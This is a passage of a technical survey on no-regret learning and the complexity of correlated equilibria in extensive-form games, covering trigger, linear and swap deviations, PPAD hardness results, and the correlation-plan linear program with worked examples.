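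Errors could still build up down the tree, because each fixed point depends on the ones above it. Existing techniques bounded this growth by the product of the numbers of actions along a path, which can be exponential in the size of the game. Anagnostides and co-authors proved a bound that uses the sum instead. The least stable part of each Markov chain is the probability that flows in from triggers higher up, and they showed that the fixed point depends on it only linearly.

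### From T^(−3/4) to nearly 1/T

Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Near-Optimal $\Phi$-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, went further and proved that trigger regret can grow as slowly as log T. The EFCE gap then shrinks like (log T)/T. They replaced multiplicative weights with an optimistic learner that uses a logarithmic penalty to keep strategies away from zero. Counting negative regret as zero, its trigger regret is at most

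a·(log T)/η + b·η·Σ (payoff changes)² − (c/η)·Σ (the player's own strategy changes)²

where a, b and c depend on the game. The payoffs change only because the other players' strategies do. When the players' bounds are added together and η is a small enough constant, the last term therefore outweighs the middle one. The total regret can't be below zero, so the sum of all squared strategy changes, over all rounds, is at most a multiple of log T. Putting this back into the middle term shows that each player's regret is also at most a multiple of log T.

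Counting negative regret as zero is essential because a bound on a sum of regrets needn't limit the largest one if others are negative. According to Anagnostides and co-authors, this problem had kept methods that split up regret as CFR does from improving on the T^(−3/4) rate.

Both fast rates assume that every player runs the algorithm and sees the payoff of every action. With simple changes, the algorithm keeps the slower 1/√T guarantee against players who don't run it. The fast rates apply to the mixture of the players' randomised strategies. If the players draw pure strategies instead, the sampling error shrinks only like 1/√T.

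### What the rates mean in rounds

The table shows how many rounds each rate needs when all constants are 1.

| Rate | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 10,000 | 100 million |
| T^(−3/4) | 465 | 215,000 |
| (log T)/T | 650 | 117,000 |

The "near-optimal" rate is slower than T^(−3/4) until the gap is below about 0.0016. The constants can change the order much more. The full bound on trigger regret in the 2022 near-optimal result, for payoffs between −1 and 1, is

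C·n·|Σ|^3.5·‖Q‖₁·|Z|·|A|·d·log T

Here n is the number of players, |Σ| the number of sequences, ‖Q‖₁ the largest possible sum of a strategy's entries, |Z| the number of leaves, |A| the largest number of actions at a decision, d the depth of a player's decisions, and C an unspecified constant. In the signalling game, the factors other than C and log T multiply to about 27,000. Even if C were 1, the bound would guarantee a gap of 0.01 only after about 47 million rounds. The older 1/√T algorithm guarantees the same gap, on the same payoff scale, after 4 million rounds.

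The theory also requires a learning rate below about 1/550,000 in this game. Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm used a rate of 1 after light tuning, so their experiments test the algorithm's design more than the theorem. They compared their algorithm with versions that use regret matching and regret matching plus on three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Goofspiel and Sheriff. Their algorithm's trigger regret seemed to grow like log T in all three games. The other algorithms sometimes had less regret, but it grew faster, except in Kuhn poker, where play settled on a Nash equilibrium after a few rounds. They recommend their algorithm when the required precision is high enough.

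The earlier T^(−3/4) algorithm reached an EFCE gap as small as that of regret matching plus, or smaller, on three-player Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, and on two-player Sheriff, where its gap was about ten times smaller. A round takes about the same amount of computation for both algorithms. However, its optimistic learner used the best of five step sizes, while regret matching plus has none to tune. The experiments also left out alternating updates and linear averaging, two techniques that speed up CFR in zero-sum games, because nobody had shown that they are safe for EFCE.

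### A cheaper route to EFCCE

Much of the work in each round goes into the Markov chains. Farina, Celli and Sandholm (2021), in *Efficient Decentralized Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Coarse Correlated Equilibrium*, showed that a learner aiming for an EFCCE can do without them. In an EFCCE, a player decides whether to disobey before seeing the recommendation, so there is one trigger for each information set instead of one for each action. The amount of probability that a rule moves at a decision then doesn't depend on how the player divides it among the actions there, and a formula gives the fixed point directly:

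x(I,a) = (1/w)·Σ λ(I′)·q(I′; I,a)·x(the player's last move before I′)

The sum runs over I and the player's earlier information sets I′ on the way to it. λ(I′) is the weight of the trigger at I′, q(I′; I,a) is the probability that its continuation plays to I and chooses a, and w is the sum of the weights. If w is zero, the player can divide the probability at I among the actions there in any way.

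In the earlier example, the player chooses a or b at A and, after b, c or d at B. Here each trigger has a weight of 1/2. The continuation for A plays a with probability 1/4 and b followed by c with probability 3/4, and the continuation for B plays d. Only the first trigger matters at A, so the player copies its continuation and plays b with probability 0.75. At B, w is 1. The first trigger contributes 0.5·0.75 = 0.375 to c, and the second contributes 0.5·0.75 = 0.375 to d.

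Computing the fixed point takes time proportional to |Σ| times the depth of the player's decisions. In the three-player Leduc game with 7,687 sequences per player, this product would be about 77,000 if the depth were ten, while the |Σ|² bound for a round of the EFCE algorithm is about 59 million.

Farina, Celli and Sandholm proved that the EFCCE gap shrinks like 1/√T with high probability, and the T^(−3/4) analysis also covers EFCCE. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues compared EFCE and EFCCE learners, both using regret matching plus, by how quickly they reduced the EFCCE gap in computing time. The EFCCE learner was faster in all four games, often by a wide margin. Optimism helped less here. Regret matching plus beat the optimistic learner in Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, and even ordinary multiplicative weights beat it in Kuhn poker.

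### Learning from sampled play

All these learners need full-information feedback. Players who see only their own moves and payoffs have to estimate what other actions would have earned. A standard method is to divide an observed payoff by the probability that the player made the moves leading to it. This estimate is right on average but very noisy for moves the player seldom makes, so the player has to keep exploring.

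Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, gave the first algorithm that learns an EFCE efficiently in this way. They use a more general concept, the K-EFCE, in which a player can disobey up to K recommendations before the mediator stops giving advice. The ordinary EFCE is the case K = 1, and larger values of K make the equilibrium stricter because they allow more deviations.

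Let X be the largest number of information sets any player has, and A the largest number of actions. Up to constants and slower-growing factors, the algorithm reaches a gap of ε after X·A^K/ε² rounds with full feedback, or X·A^(K+1)/ε² plays of the game with sampled feedback. For an EFCE, where K = 1, sampling therefore multiplies the requirement by A. Ignoring the same factors, a game with 1,000 two-way decisions per player would take about 20 million rounds with full feedback, or 40 million plays with sampled feedback, to reach a gap of 0.01. Both counts grow as 1/ε², as they do for the basic dynamics, which is faster than the growth for optimistic methods with full feedback.

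### A lower limit on the number of rounds

Faster rates describe what happens when the game stays the same and the gap shrinks. Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, studied the opposite case, in which the gap stays at some small constant and the game grows. They consider learners who randomise independently in each round, so that T rounds produce a mixture of T independent profiles. If some problems in PPAD take longer than quasi-polynomial time (n raised to a power of log n), then polynomial-time learners can't reach even an approximate NFCCE in every three-player game tree within

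2^((log₂ |I|)^(1−o(1)))

rounds. |I| is the number of information sets, and o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as the game grows.

The proof relies on the fact that, when a plan is made from the record of play, a player who watches the others move can gradually work out which round the mediator secretly drew. Peng and Rubinstein take a game of private information in which even an approximate Nash equilibrium is hard to find, and repeat it H times. If H is at least about (log T)/ε², the players can predict one another's strategies well in most repetitions. In those repetitions they face independent opponents, so the plan must contain an approximate Nash equilibrium of the hard game. The algorithm would then have found that equilibrium faster than the game's hardness allows.

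Repeating a game can also create new equilibria, in which players cooperate because they fear later punishment. To remove these, Peng and Rubinstein add a third player, the kibitzer, who picks one of the other two players and tries to find a better action than the one that player chose. The picked player earns only the payoff of their own action minus the payoff of the kibitzer's, and the kibitzer earns the negative of that difference.

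The limit grows faster than any fixed power of log |I| but more slowly than |I| itself. For a tree with about a million information sets, log₂ |I| is 20, so an exponent of 0.9 would give a limit of about 29,000 rounds. Because the limit is below |I|, it is consistent with the polynomial bounds above. CFR-style learners nearly match it, reaching an NFCCE of constant accuracy in a number of rounds roughly proportional to |I|. The limit is also consistent with the (log T)/T rate, whose constant grows with the game, but it means that no learning rule can remove that growth if the players randomise independently and compute in polynomial time. The ellipsoid method is consistent with the limit because it may mix far more profiles.

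Peng and Rubinstein state the result for the NFCCE gap, and it carries over to the EFCE gap with a smaller threshold. A player who ignores the mediator from the start sets off one trigger for each action at each of their first decision points. The EFCE gap limits the gain from each trigger separately, so these gains can add up. The limit on rounds therefore applies to EFCE gaps below the constant divided by the total number of actions at those decision points.

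For games in which each player learns a private type and then moves once, Peng and Rubinstein give learning algorithms that reach an approximate NFCE, and so an approximate EFCE, in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the number of types. With m actions and a gap of 3ε, that number is (ln m/ε²)^(1/ε), which already exceeds 10¹⁸ for two actions and a gap of 0.3.

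## What if players can deviate in richer ways?

In the trigger deviations that define an EFCE, a player who stops following the mediator's recommendations never resumes. Even if no player can gain from these deviations, one may still gain by returning to the advice later, or by finding out what the mediator would have recommended in a different position. Ruling out profitable deviations from a larger set gives a stronger guarantee and leaves the mediator fewer plans to choose from.

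Both parts of the template of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, learning over the set of rules Φ and finding a fixed point, also take more computation as Φ grows.

### Returning to the advice

An EFCE mediator can leave the envelopes empty at decision points that its plan rules out. CFR, however, chooses probabilities at every decision point, including those that the player currently avoids. If a mediator drew a round from the record of CFR play and handed out its moves for every decision point, a player could disobey once, then open the next envelope and follow it. Trigger deviations don't include this, so an EFCE guards against it only if the envelopes off the plan are empty or contain moves that reveal nothing.

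It takes a lot of computation to guard against a player who can look into every envelope. After ten two-way decisions, there are 1,024 sequences of advice that the player may have seen. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, reduced this number by hiding some of the advice. At each information set, their deviating player can

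- follow the recommendation without looking at it first;
- choose a move without looking at the recommendation;
- look at the recommendation and then choose.

A behavioural deviation is a full set of instructions for making these choices. In a trigger deviation, for example, the player follows the recommendations for a while, looks at one, and then chooses without looking until the end of the game. In an agent-form deviation, the player changes one move and then goes back to following the recommendations.

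Morrill and co-authors combined these patterns into partial sequence deviations, in which the player follows recommendations, then chooses independently, then follows again, with each phase lasting as long as the player likes. In the strongest version, the player may look at the recommendation at both switches. A player with 1,000 two-way decisions, at most ten deep, has roughly 80,000 deviations of this kind, compared with about 4 million if every behavioural deviation along a single path were allowed.

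The numbers are this small because each deviation changes play along only one path through the player's decisions. The 2021 paper stated that the strongest version nevertheless covers every trigger deviation. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) corrected that claim in a revised version, after MacQueen found a counterexample to a similar one.

A deviation across several paths can be profitable even when no deviation along a single path is. For example, a player can stay out and earn 0, or enter and lose 1. After entry, chance picks one of two branches with equal probability, and in each the player earns 1.5 from the right move and 0 from the wrong one. Suppose the plan recommends staying out, and recommends the wrong move in both branches. Entering and correcting one branch earns −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so no deviation along a single path is profitable, but entering and correcting both earns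 −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

The corrected version therefore also measures the gain from each information set onwards, as if the player had played to reach it. This gives each branch its own gain. Morrill and colleagues' algorithm meets this stricter condition, so its guarantee still covers trigger deviations.

### One procedure for many kinds of deviation

The algorithm, extensive-form regret minimisation (EFR), is CFR with a record of what a deviating player would remember. Take the player who chooses a or b at decision A and, after b, chooses c or d at decision B. Suppose the current strategy plays a with probability 0.25. A deviating player can reach B with three different memories:

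- they followed the advice to play b (probability 0.75);
- they looked, saw a, and played b anyway (probability 0.25);
- they played b without looking (probability 1).

EFR keeps a separate regret total for each memory and each way of changing the action, such as "replace c with d" or "always play c". Each round has four steps:

1. Working down from the root, EFR computes the probability of every memory from the player's strategy higher up.
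2. For each change, it multiplies the positive regret totals by the current probabilities of their memories and adds up the products.
3. It mixes the changes in proportion to these sums and plays a local strategy that the mixture leaves unchanged.
4. After the round, it multiplies each change's counterfactual regret by the probability of each memory and adds the result to the total.

EFR becomes ordinary CFR if it keeps only the memory state of a player who has never looked at a recommendation, and only changes of the form "always play c". The memory states of a player who saw a particular recommended move and disobeyed it give the trigger regrets of ICFR.

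With payoffs between −U and U, the bound on any total after T rounds is 2U√(MωT), where M is the largest number of memories for one change and ω is the largest number of changes that affect one action. At B, M is 3 and ω is 2, so the bound is about 2.4 times CFR's. The richer deviations increase storage more than they increase the number of rounds. With two actions and ten earlier decisions, the strongest partial sequence version needs about 80 totals at an information set where CFR needs two.

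Morrill and colleagues tested EFR on benchmark games from the open-source library OpenSpiel. Stronger deviation types typically led to better results. In games small enough to run both, the strongest partial sequence type often did nearly as well as the full set of behavioural deviations. No theorem guarantees that stronger types do better, because regret compares a player's results with what they would have earned against the same opponents' moves, and opponents who also learn would have moved differently.

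### Judging play in hindsight

Morrill and colleagues use these results to argue for a standard of good play they call hindsight rationality. A Nash player chooses a best reply to beliefs about the others, but a game with several equilibria gives little guidance on which beliefs to hold. A hindsight-rational player needs no beliefs and only has to make sure that no deviation in a chosen set would have improved their past play. If all players do this, their average joint play approaches an equilibrium. The mediator is then just a way to describe the players' past joint play, and a larger set of deviations is better because it holds each player to a higher standard.

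Someone who wants a mediator for its own sake can reply that some of these deviations are impossible when a real mediator controls the envelopes, and that requiring an equilibrium to withstand them anyway lowers welfare. In von Stengel and Forges's signalling game, the best EFCE has a total payoff of 10, while every NFCE has a total payoff of 6. Hindsight rationality also doesn't help players choose among equilibria.

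The reply is convincing for a simulator or trading platform that can enforce the rules about envelopes, but it is weak for a program that plays against strangers, because nobody gives that program advice.

### All linear rules

*Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2023) extended the deviation set Φ to every rule that multiplies a sequence-form strategy by a matrix and always returns a valid strategy. Trigger deviations have this form, so every linear-deviation correlated equilibrium (LCE) is also an EFCE.

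The signalling game shows that the LCE can be stricter than the EFCE. One linear rule has the bad sender use the signal that the mediator chose for the good type, by copying x(good, X) to x(bad, X) and x(good, Y) to x(bad, Y). In the coin-flipping EFCE, this raises the bad sender's payoff from 3 to 6, an average gain of 1.5 over both types. The good sender can copy the bad type's signal in the same way, so in an LCE both types must get l with the same probability. That probability must be zero for the same reason as in an NFCE, so every LCE of this game gives payoffs of (0, 6).

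Zhang, Farina and Sandholm gave LCEs a more intuitive interpretation in 2024. At any time, a player can claim, truthfully or not, to be at one of their information sets, and the mediator replies with its recommendation there. The claims must follow a single path through the player's decisions, so a bad sender can ask as the good type but can't then also ask as the bad type. In an NFCE, the player sees all the recommendations at once. Farina and Pipis used a computer search to find a game in which some LCE is not an NFCE.

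Their algorithm relies on describing all valid matrices with about |Σ|² linear constraints, where |Σ| is the player's number of sequences. The rule's output is a sum of contributions from the player's possible last moves, and the last moves at any one decision must all contribute the same total amounts. In the copying rule, the good type's signal X contributes the whole strategy "X for both types", Y contributes "Y for both types", and the bad type's signals contribute nothing.

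In each round, the player solves a linear program to find a strategy that the current matrix leaves unchanged. After seeing the payoffs, the player adjusts the matrix to favour rules that would have earned more, then replaces the result with the nearest valid matrix. If every entry of the payoff vector lies between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times |Σ|²√T, and each round takes polynomial time.

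For the three-player Leduc game with 7,687 sequences per player, the matrix has 59 million entries, all of which the player must adjust together. The trigger algorithm can split its work into small Markov chains, but linear rules have no such local structure. For the same reason, the optimistic method whose trigger regret grows like log T does not extend directly to linear rules. Finding the best LCE is NP-hard in two-player games with chance moves.

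Farina and Pipis compared their linear-swap algorithm with the trigger-regret algorithm. Both reduced trigger regret, but the trigger-regret algorithm's linear-swap regret was erratic and showed little sign of vanishing. The comparison confirms that the two guarantees differ in practice, but it does not show that the linear-swap algorithm can handle large games.

*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method that never searches through rules. The player keeps two records. One pairs each round's payoffs with the strategy the player used, and the other pairs imagined payoffs with the best replies to them. A player who always played a best reply would have no linear-swap regret, so in each round the player solves a zero-sum game to find a strategy that keeps the two records close to each other.

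For a strategy set of dimension d and payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times d√T. They state that 16d³/ε² rounds are enough for an average regret of ε, whereas the earlier method for general convex sets needs at least d⁸/ε². Their regret bound implies that a number of rounds proportional to d²/ε² is enough. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on d√T for every convex set, but the set in their proof does not come from a game tree, so lower regret may be possible for game trees.

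The same method protects the player from manipulation. An opponent who knows how a player learns can sometimes steer them into bad strategies. In the long run, such an opponent gains no more against this algorithm than they would by committing to one strategy and letting the player reply optimally.

### Polynomial rules and fixed points on average

A player who can ask the mediator two separate series of questions can use rules that are not linear. Suppose a card player with hand 3 asks what the mediator would recommend for hand 1 and for hand 2, and raises only if both answers are "raise". For pure strategies, the new strategy's entry for raising with hand 3 is the product x(1, raise)·x(2, raise), a polynomial of degree two.

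*Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) studies players with access to k mediators. One mediator allows the linear deviation rules, and N mediators allow every possible rule, where N is the number of entries in a strategy. The paper's algorithm reduces average regret to ε in N^(O(k))/ε² rounds, which is polynomial for any fixed k.

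The usual template fails here because a strategy that a nonlinear rule leaves unchanged can be very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues proved that even for rules of degree two, learning is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium if the player must choose a single set of independent local probabilities in each round. They avoid this problem by letting the player choose a probability distribution over strategies. The player then only needs to find an expected fixed point, which is a distribution whose average strategy stays the same when the rule φ is applied to every strategy in it.

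To find one, the player starts with any strategy x₁ and applies the rule repeatedly, so that x₂ = φ(x₁), x₃ = φ(x₂) and so on. After L steps, the player mixes x₁ to x_L equally. The average change is

(1/L) Σ [φ(xₗ) − xₗ] = (1/L)·[φ(x_L) − x₁]

because all the intermediate terms cancel. For a rule that swaps actions a and b, starting from a gives the sequence a, b, a, b. An equal mixture has the same average before and after the swap. Payoffs are linear in the strategy, so if the average does not change, neither does the player's expected payoff, which is all that the regret argument needs.

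Reaching an error of one in a billion would take about a billion steps. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) uses the ellipsoid method to find expected fixed points in time that grows only with the number of digits of accuracy. The number of rounds its learning algorithm needs is polynomial in N and m, divided by ε², where m is the number of coefficients that describe a rule.

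The 2024 bound for polynomial rules of degree ℓ was N raised to a multiple of (ℓd)³, where d is the depth of the game tree. For degree two and depth five, the exponent is around 1,000. The new bound doesn't depend on the depth, but it depends on m, which is large. A general rule of degree two for the Leduc player with 7,687 sequences has over 200 billion coefficients. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the number of rounds must grow at least like √m, up to a limit that depends on ε, so some dependence on m is unavoidable.

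### Every possible rule

If Φ contains every rule that turns one pure strategy into another, Φ-regret is swap regret, and the average joint play approaches an NFCE. Blum and Mansour's classic algorithm for swap regret takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of pure strategies, which is exponential in the size of the game tree.

In 2023, two teams (Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich; Peng and Rubinstein) independently found algorithms that need only N^(Õ(1/ε)) rounds, which is polynomial in N when ε is fixed. The tilde hides logarithmic factors, and even without them, a strategy with 1,000 entries and an error of 0.1 would take 10³⁰ rounds.

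In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved that no learner can be much faster in general. In their decision problem, the learner picks a row, the environment picks a column, and the learner answers yes or no. A pure strategy is a row with a pattern of yes and no answers.

The adversary starts from a one-shot problem known to be hard and represents each action in that problem by a random pattern. Long random patterns are nearly uncorrelated, so matching one hardly helps with another, and the learner can't guess a pattern before the adversary has used it. The learner therefore faces nearly the same difficulty as in the one-shot problem, although the payoffs remain linear.

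In some trees, every learner needs more than

exp(c·min(N^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

rounds to bring its average swap regret below ε, for some constant c. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power. The result first circulated in 2024, and it rules out learning in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε. The small exponents make it weak at realistic sizes. With c = 1, even a strategy with 10¹⁴ entries gives a limit of at most about 22,000 rounds. The theorem also concerns a learner facing an adversary, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that computes an NFCE with full knowledge of the game.

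The table compares the learning methods. N is the number of entries in a strategy, A is the number of actions at a decision, and d is the depth of the player's decisions.

| Deviations ruled out | Equilibrium | Cost of learning | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed strategy | NFCCE | About N steps per round | Yes |
| Trigger deviations | EFCE | About N² steps per round, plus Markov chains | Yes |
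| Strongest partial sequences | A stricter form of EFCE | About dA³ totals per information set | Yes |
| All linear rules | LCE | Linear program and update of an N×N matrix per round | One comparison |
| Questions to k mediators | No common name | N^(O(k))/ε² rounds | None |
| Rules with m coefficients | No common name | Polynomial in N and m, divided by ε² | None |
| All rules | NFCE | N^(Õ(1/ε)) rounds | None |

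### How hard is it to find any NFCE?

An algorithm that knows the whole game could avoid the limits on learning. Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of its task using the class PPAD, which contains the search problems that reduce to finding another end of a path, given one end, in a huge graph made up only of directed paths and cycles. Another end always exists, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the hardest problems in PPAD, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table.

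The proof by Cheval and colleagues that finding an exact NFCE is in PPAD dates from November 2026 and holds for any number of players. They derived it interactively with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model. Their method has four steps:

1. Solve a PPAD problem to find an approximate Nash equilibrium with a very small error.
2. Write each player's strategy as a short mixture of pure strategies.
3. Combine the players' mixtures one player at a time. After each step, discard joint plans that are not needed to keep every player's gain from every deviation exactly the same.
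4. Solve a linear program for new probabilities on the remaining joint plans, which make the equilibrium exact.

The last step works because the smallest error achievable with a short list of joint plans is either zero or larger than a tiny threshold that depends on the game. The error in step 1 is below that threshold, so some choice of probabilities makes it zero. For two players with ten two-way decisions each, the final list has at most 221 joint plans out of more than a million.

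For two players, PPAD algorithms could already find an exact Nash equilibrium, which is also an NFCE. The theorem is more useful in games with three or more players, where the only Nash equilibria may have irrational probabilities. But it offers little to a mediator who wants to raise welfare, because the method starts from nearly independent play.

Cheval and colleagues also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete (as hard as any in PPAD) for two players if the number of joint plans in the NFCE is limited to roughly the square of the game's size. Their proof uses a public coin toss to choose between a payoff table and a matching game, in which each player picks one of m labels, and player 1 wants the labels to match while player 2 wants them to differ.

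In any NFCE, each player's advice must leave the other's label completely unpredictable, which takes at least m² joint plans. If the limit on joint plans is only slightly above m², few are left to correlate the players' choices in the table, so those choices must be almost independent and form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table. With a 10×10 table and 8,192 labels, the error is at most about 0.03 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. If the limit were twice m², the same argument would only guarantee an error of at most 0.59, which is too large to be useful.

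*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hardness result holds for any polynomial limit on the number of plans in a wider class of games, where each player's strategies form a polytope described by linear inequalities. The proof uses games of imitation, in which one player tries to match the other's choice, and the other tries to match a function f of the first player's choice. In a correlated equilibrium, the recommended points form a finite set in which each point is a weighted average of values of f at points in the set. The paper shows that finding such a set is as hard as finding a single point that f leaves unchanged.

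Their result covers equilibria with an exponentially small error. It extends to larger, polynomially small errors if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. OpenAI recently announced a proof of the conjecture, but Anagnostides and colleagues are keeping the extension conditional until human experts have verified that proof. Strategies in a game tree also form a polytope, but of a special kind that the result of Anagnostides and colleagues does not cover. It is therefore still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact NFCE of a game tree when it may use more joint plans than Cheval and colleagues allow.

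## How is the best equilibrium computed in a two-player game?

When players minimise regret, nobody controls which EFCE they reach. For two-player games without chance moves, the linear program of von Stengel and Forges finds the best EFCE, but solving it takes more than 500 gigabytes of memory for one Battleship game on a board of six cells. Iterative methods solve the same problem with far less memory.

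### The correlation plan

If two players each have ten two-way decisions, there are over a million pairs of pure strategies, too many for a linear program to give each its own variable. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* replaces the million probabilities with a much smaller table, the correlation plan, which has a row for each of Player 1's sequences and a column for each of Player 2's. A sequence is either an action at an information set or the empty sequence ∅ of a player who has not moved yet.

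The entry ξ[σ₁,σ₂] is the probability that the mediator draws a pair of strategies in which Player 1's strategy makes every move in σ₁ and Player 2's makes every move in σ₂. The two players with ten decisions each have 21 sequences, so their table has at most 441 entries.

In larger games, most entries are unnecessary, because the plan only needs entries for relevant pairs of sequences. A pair is relevant if either sequence is empty or if their information sets are connected, meaning that some path from the root passes through both. In Battleship, for example, Player 1's decision after Player 2 has fired at cell 1 is not connected to Player 2's decision after firing first at cell 2, because no single play of the game contains both. In one Battleship game, the players have about 15,000 and 47,000 sequences, which makes 700 million pairs, but only 3.89 million are relevant.

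*Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019) uses a small game to show how the table works. Player 1 chooses L or R. Player 2 sees the choice, then picks c or d after L, and e or f after R. Every pair is relevant because every path passes through Player 1's decision. The table shows one possible plan.

| | ∅ | c | d | e | f |
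|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| L | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

The entry 0.2 for L and e means that, in a fifth of the mediator's draws, Player 1 hears L while Player 2's envelope for the decision after R contains e. These moves can't both happen if Player 1 obeys, but the plan still needs the entry because it describes what Player 1 would face after disobeying.

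A valid plan has nonnegative entries and satisfies three kinds of consistency constraint:

ξ[∅,∅] = 1

Σₐ ξ[(I₁,a), σ₂] = ξ[Player 1's last move before I₁, σ₂]

Σₐ ξ[σ₁, (I₂,a)] = ξ[σ₁, Player 2's last move before I₂]

The second line applies to every information set I₁ of Player 1 and every sequence σ₂ relevant to it, and the third line is the same with the players swapped. Each row and each column therefore satisfies the sequence-form constraints. In row L of the table, 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. In column c, 0.5 and 0.1 add up to the 0.6 at the top.

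There are at most 1 + |I₁|·|Σ₂| + |Σ₁|·|I₂| constraints, where |Iᵢ| and |Σᵢ| count player i's information sets and sequences. The small game has 1 + 1·5 + 3·2 = 12 constraints.

Every distribution over pairs of pure strategies yields a table that satisfies these constraints. Von Stengel and Forges proved that in two-player games without chance moves, every table that satisfies them also comes from some distribution. In the small game, the mediator can build that distribution by first drawing L with probability 0.6. If it draws L, it then draws c with probability 0.5/0.6 and, separately, e with probability 0.2/0.6. The plan doesn't specify how often c occurs together with e, and no player's incentives depend on it, because Player 2 faces only one of the two decisions in any play.

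### Turning incentives into a linear program

The correlation plan contains everything that the trigger conditions need. Let σ₁(z) and σ₂(z) be the players' last moves before leaf z. Player 1 has no reason to disobey at the trigger (I,a) if, for every continuation strategy y,

Σ u₁(z)·ξ[σ₁(z), σ₂(z)] ≥ Σ u₁(z)·ξ[(I,a), σ₂(z)]·y(σ₁(z))

The left-hand sum is over the leaves after action a at I, and the right-hand sum is over all leaves after I. All the pairs in these sums are relevant because I and the other player's moves before the leaf z lie on the same path.

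For a fixed y, the condition is linear in ξ, but a player can have exponentially many pure continuations. The linear program avoids listing them by adding a variable V(I′) for each trigger and each of the player's information sets I′ at or below I. The variable is an upper bound on what the player can earn from I′ onwards after setting off the trigger. For every action a′ at I′, the program requires

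V(I′) ≥ Σ u₁(z)·ξ[(I,a), σ₂(z)] + Σ V(I″)

where the first sum covers the leaves at which a′ is Player 1's last move, and the second covers the information sets I″ that Player 1 can reach next. The calculation of the EFCE gap uses the same upward pass, with a maximum in place of the inequalities. Finally, V(I) must not exceed what Player 1 earns by obeying, which is the left-hand side of the trigger condition. If some continuation earned more, V(I) would have to be both above and below the payoff from obeying, and the program would reject the plan.

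A sequence matters only to triggers at the same decision point or an earlier one. If A is the largest number of actions at a decision and d is the depth of a player's decisions, each player therefore adds at most about |Σ|·A·d inequalities. The program then maximises

Σ (u₁(z) + u₂(z))·ξ[σ₁(z), σ₂(z)]

over all leaves, or any other linear objective, such as one player's payoff.

Suppose that the small game has these payoffs, with Player 1's first:

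| Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| L, then c | 3, 3 |
| L, then d | 0, 0 |
| R, then e | 4, 1 |
| R, then f | 0, 0 |

The highest total payoff is 6, which the players get from L and c. If Player 1 is told to play L, obeying is worth 3·ξ[L,c] and switching to R is worth 4·ξ[L,e]. With ξ[L,c] = 1, the program's constraint becomes ξ[L,e] ≤ 3/4. The mediator therefore always recommends L and c, but puts f in Player 2's envelope for the decision after R with probability at least 1/4.

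If Player 1 chose R, Player 2 would prefer e to f. The EFCE conditions still allow the threat to play f, because an obedient Player 1 never chooses R and so every term in Player 2's conditions at that decision is zero. If Player 2 always played e there, Player 1 would choose R, and the total would be 5.

### A mediator against a deviator

The same problem can take the form of a two-player zero-sum game. Farina and colleagues gave this version in the paper that introduced the Battleship and Sheriff benchmarks. A mediator picks a correlation plan ξ. A deviator picks a player, a trigger and a continuation strategy y, and earns what that player would gain by deviating in this way:

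Σ u(z)·ξ[(I,a), σ(z)]·y(z) − Σ u(z)·ξ[σ₁(z), σ₂(z)]

Here σ(z) is the obedient player's last move, and the sums cover the same leaves as in the trigger condition. The EFCE gap of ξ is the most that the deviator can earn against ξ, so a mediator who minimises the gap finds an EFCE.

The deviator may also randomise, with a weight λ on each trigger. The payoff then contains the product of λ and y, so it isn't linear in them as separate variables. Treating λ·y as a single vector, as the sequence form does for a player's strategy, makes the payoff linear in each side's choice. This gives a saddle-point problem, in which both sides' choices have polynomial size when the game has no chance moves.

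The value of this game is always zero. An EFCE always exists, and the deviator can't earn more than zero against it. The deviator can always earn at least zero by choosing a trigger at one of the player's final moves and then playing the recommended action anyway.

When the mediator's plan is fixed, the deviator's problem is a linear program whose dual has the variables V(I′) described above. Replacing the deviator's maximisation with the dual minimisation gives a single linear program over the plan and the V variables.

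To ask for a minimum welfare τ, Farina and colleagues give the deviator one more option, which is to collect the shortfall in welfare. If g(ξ) is the EFCE gap and W(ξ) is the players' total payoff, the mediator now minimises

max over λ between 0 and 1 of (1 − λ)·g(ξ) + λ·[τ − W(ξ)]

This is the larger of the gap and the shortfall. In the small game with τ = 6, a plan that always recommends R and e has no gap, but its total is 5, so it has a shortfall of 1. A plan that recommends L and c, with f as the threat, has neither a gap nor a shortfall.

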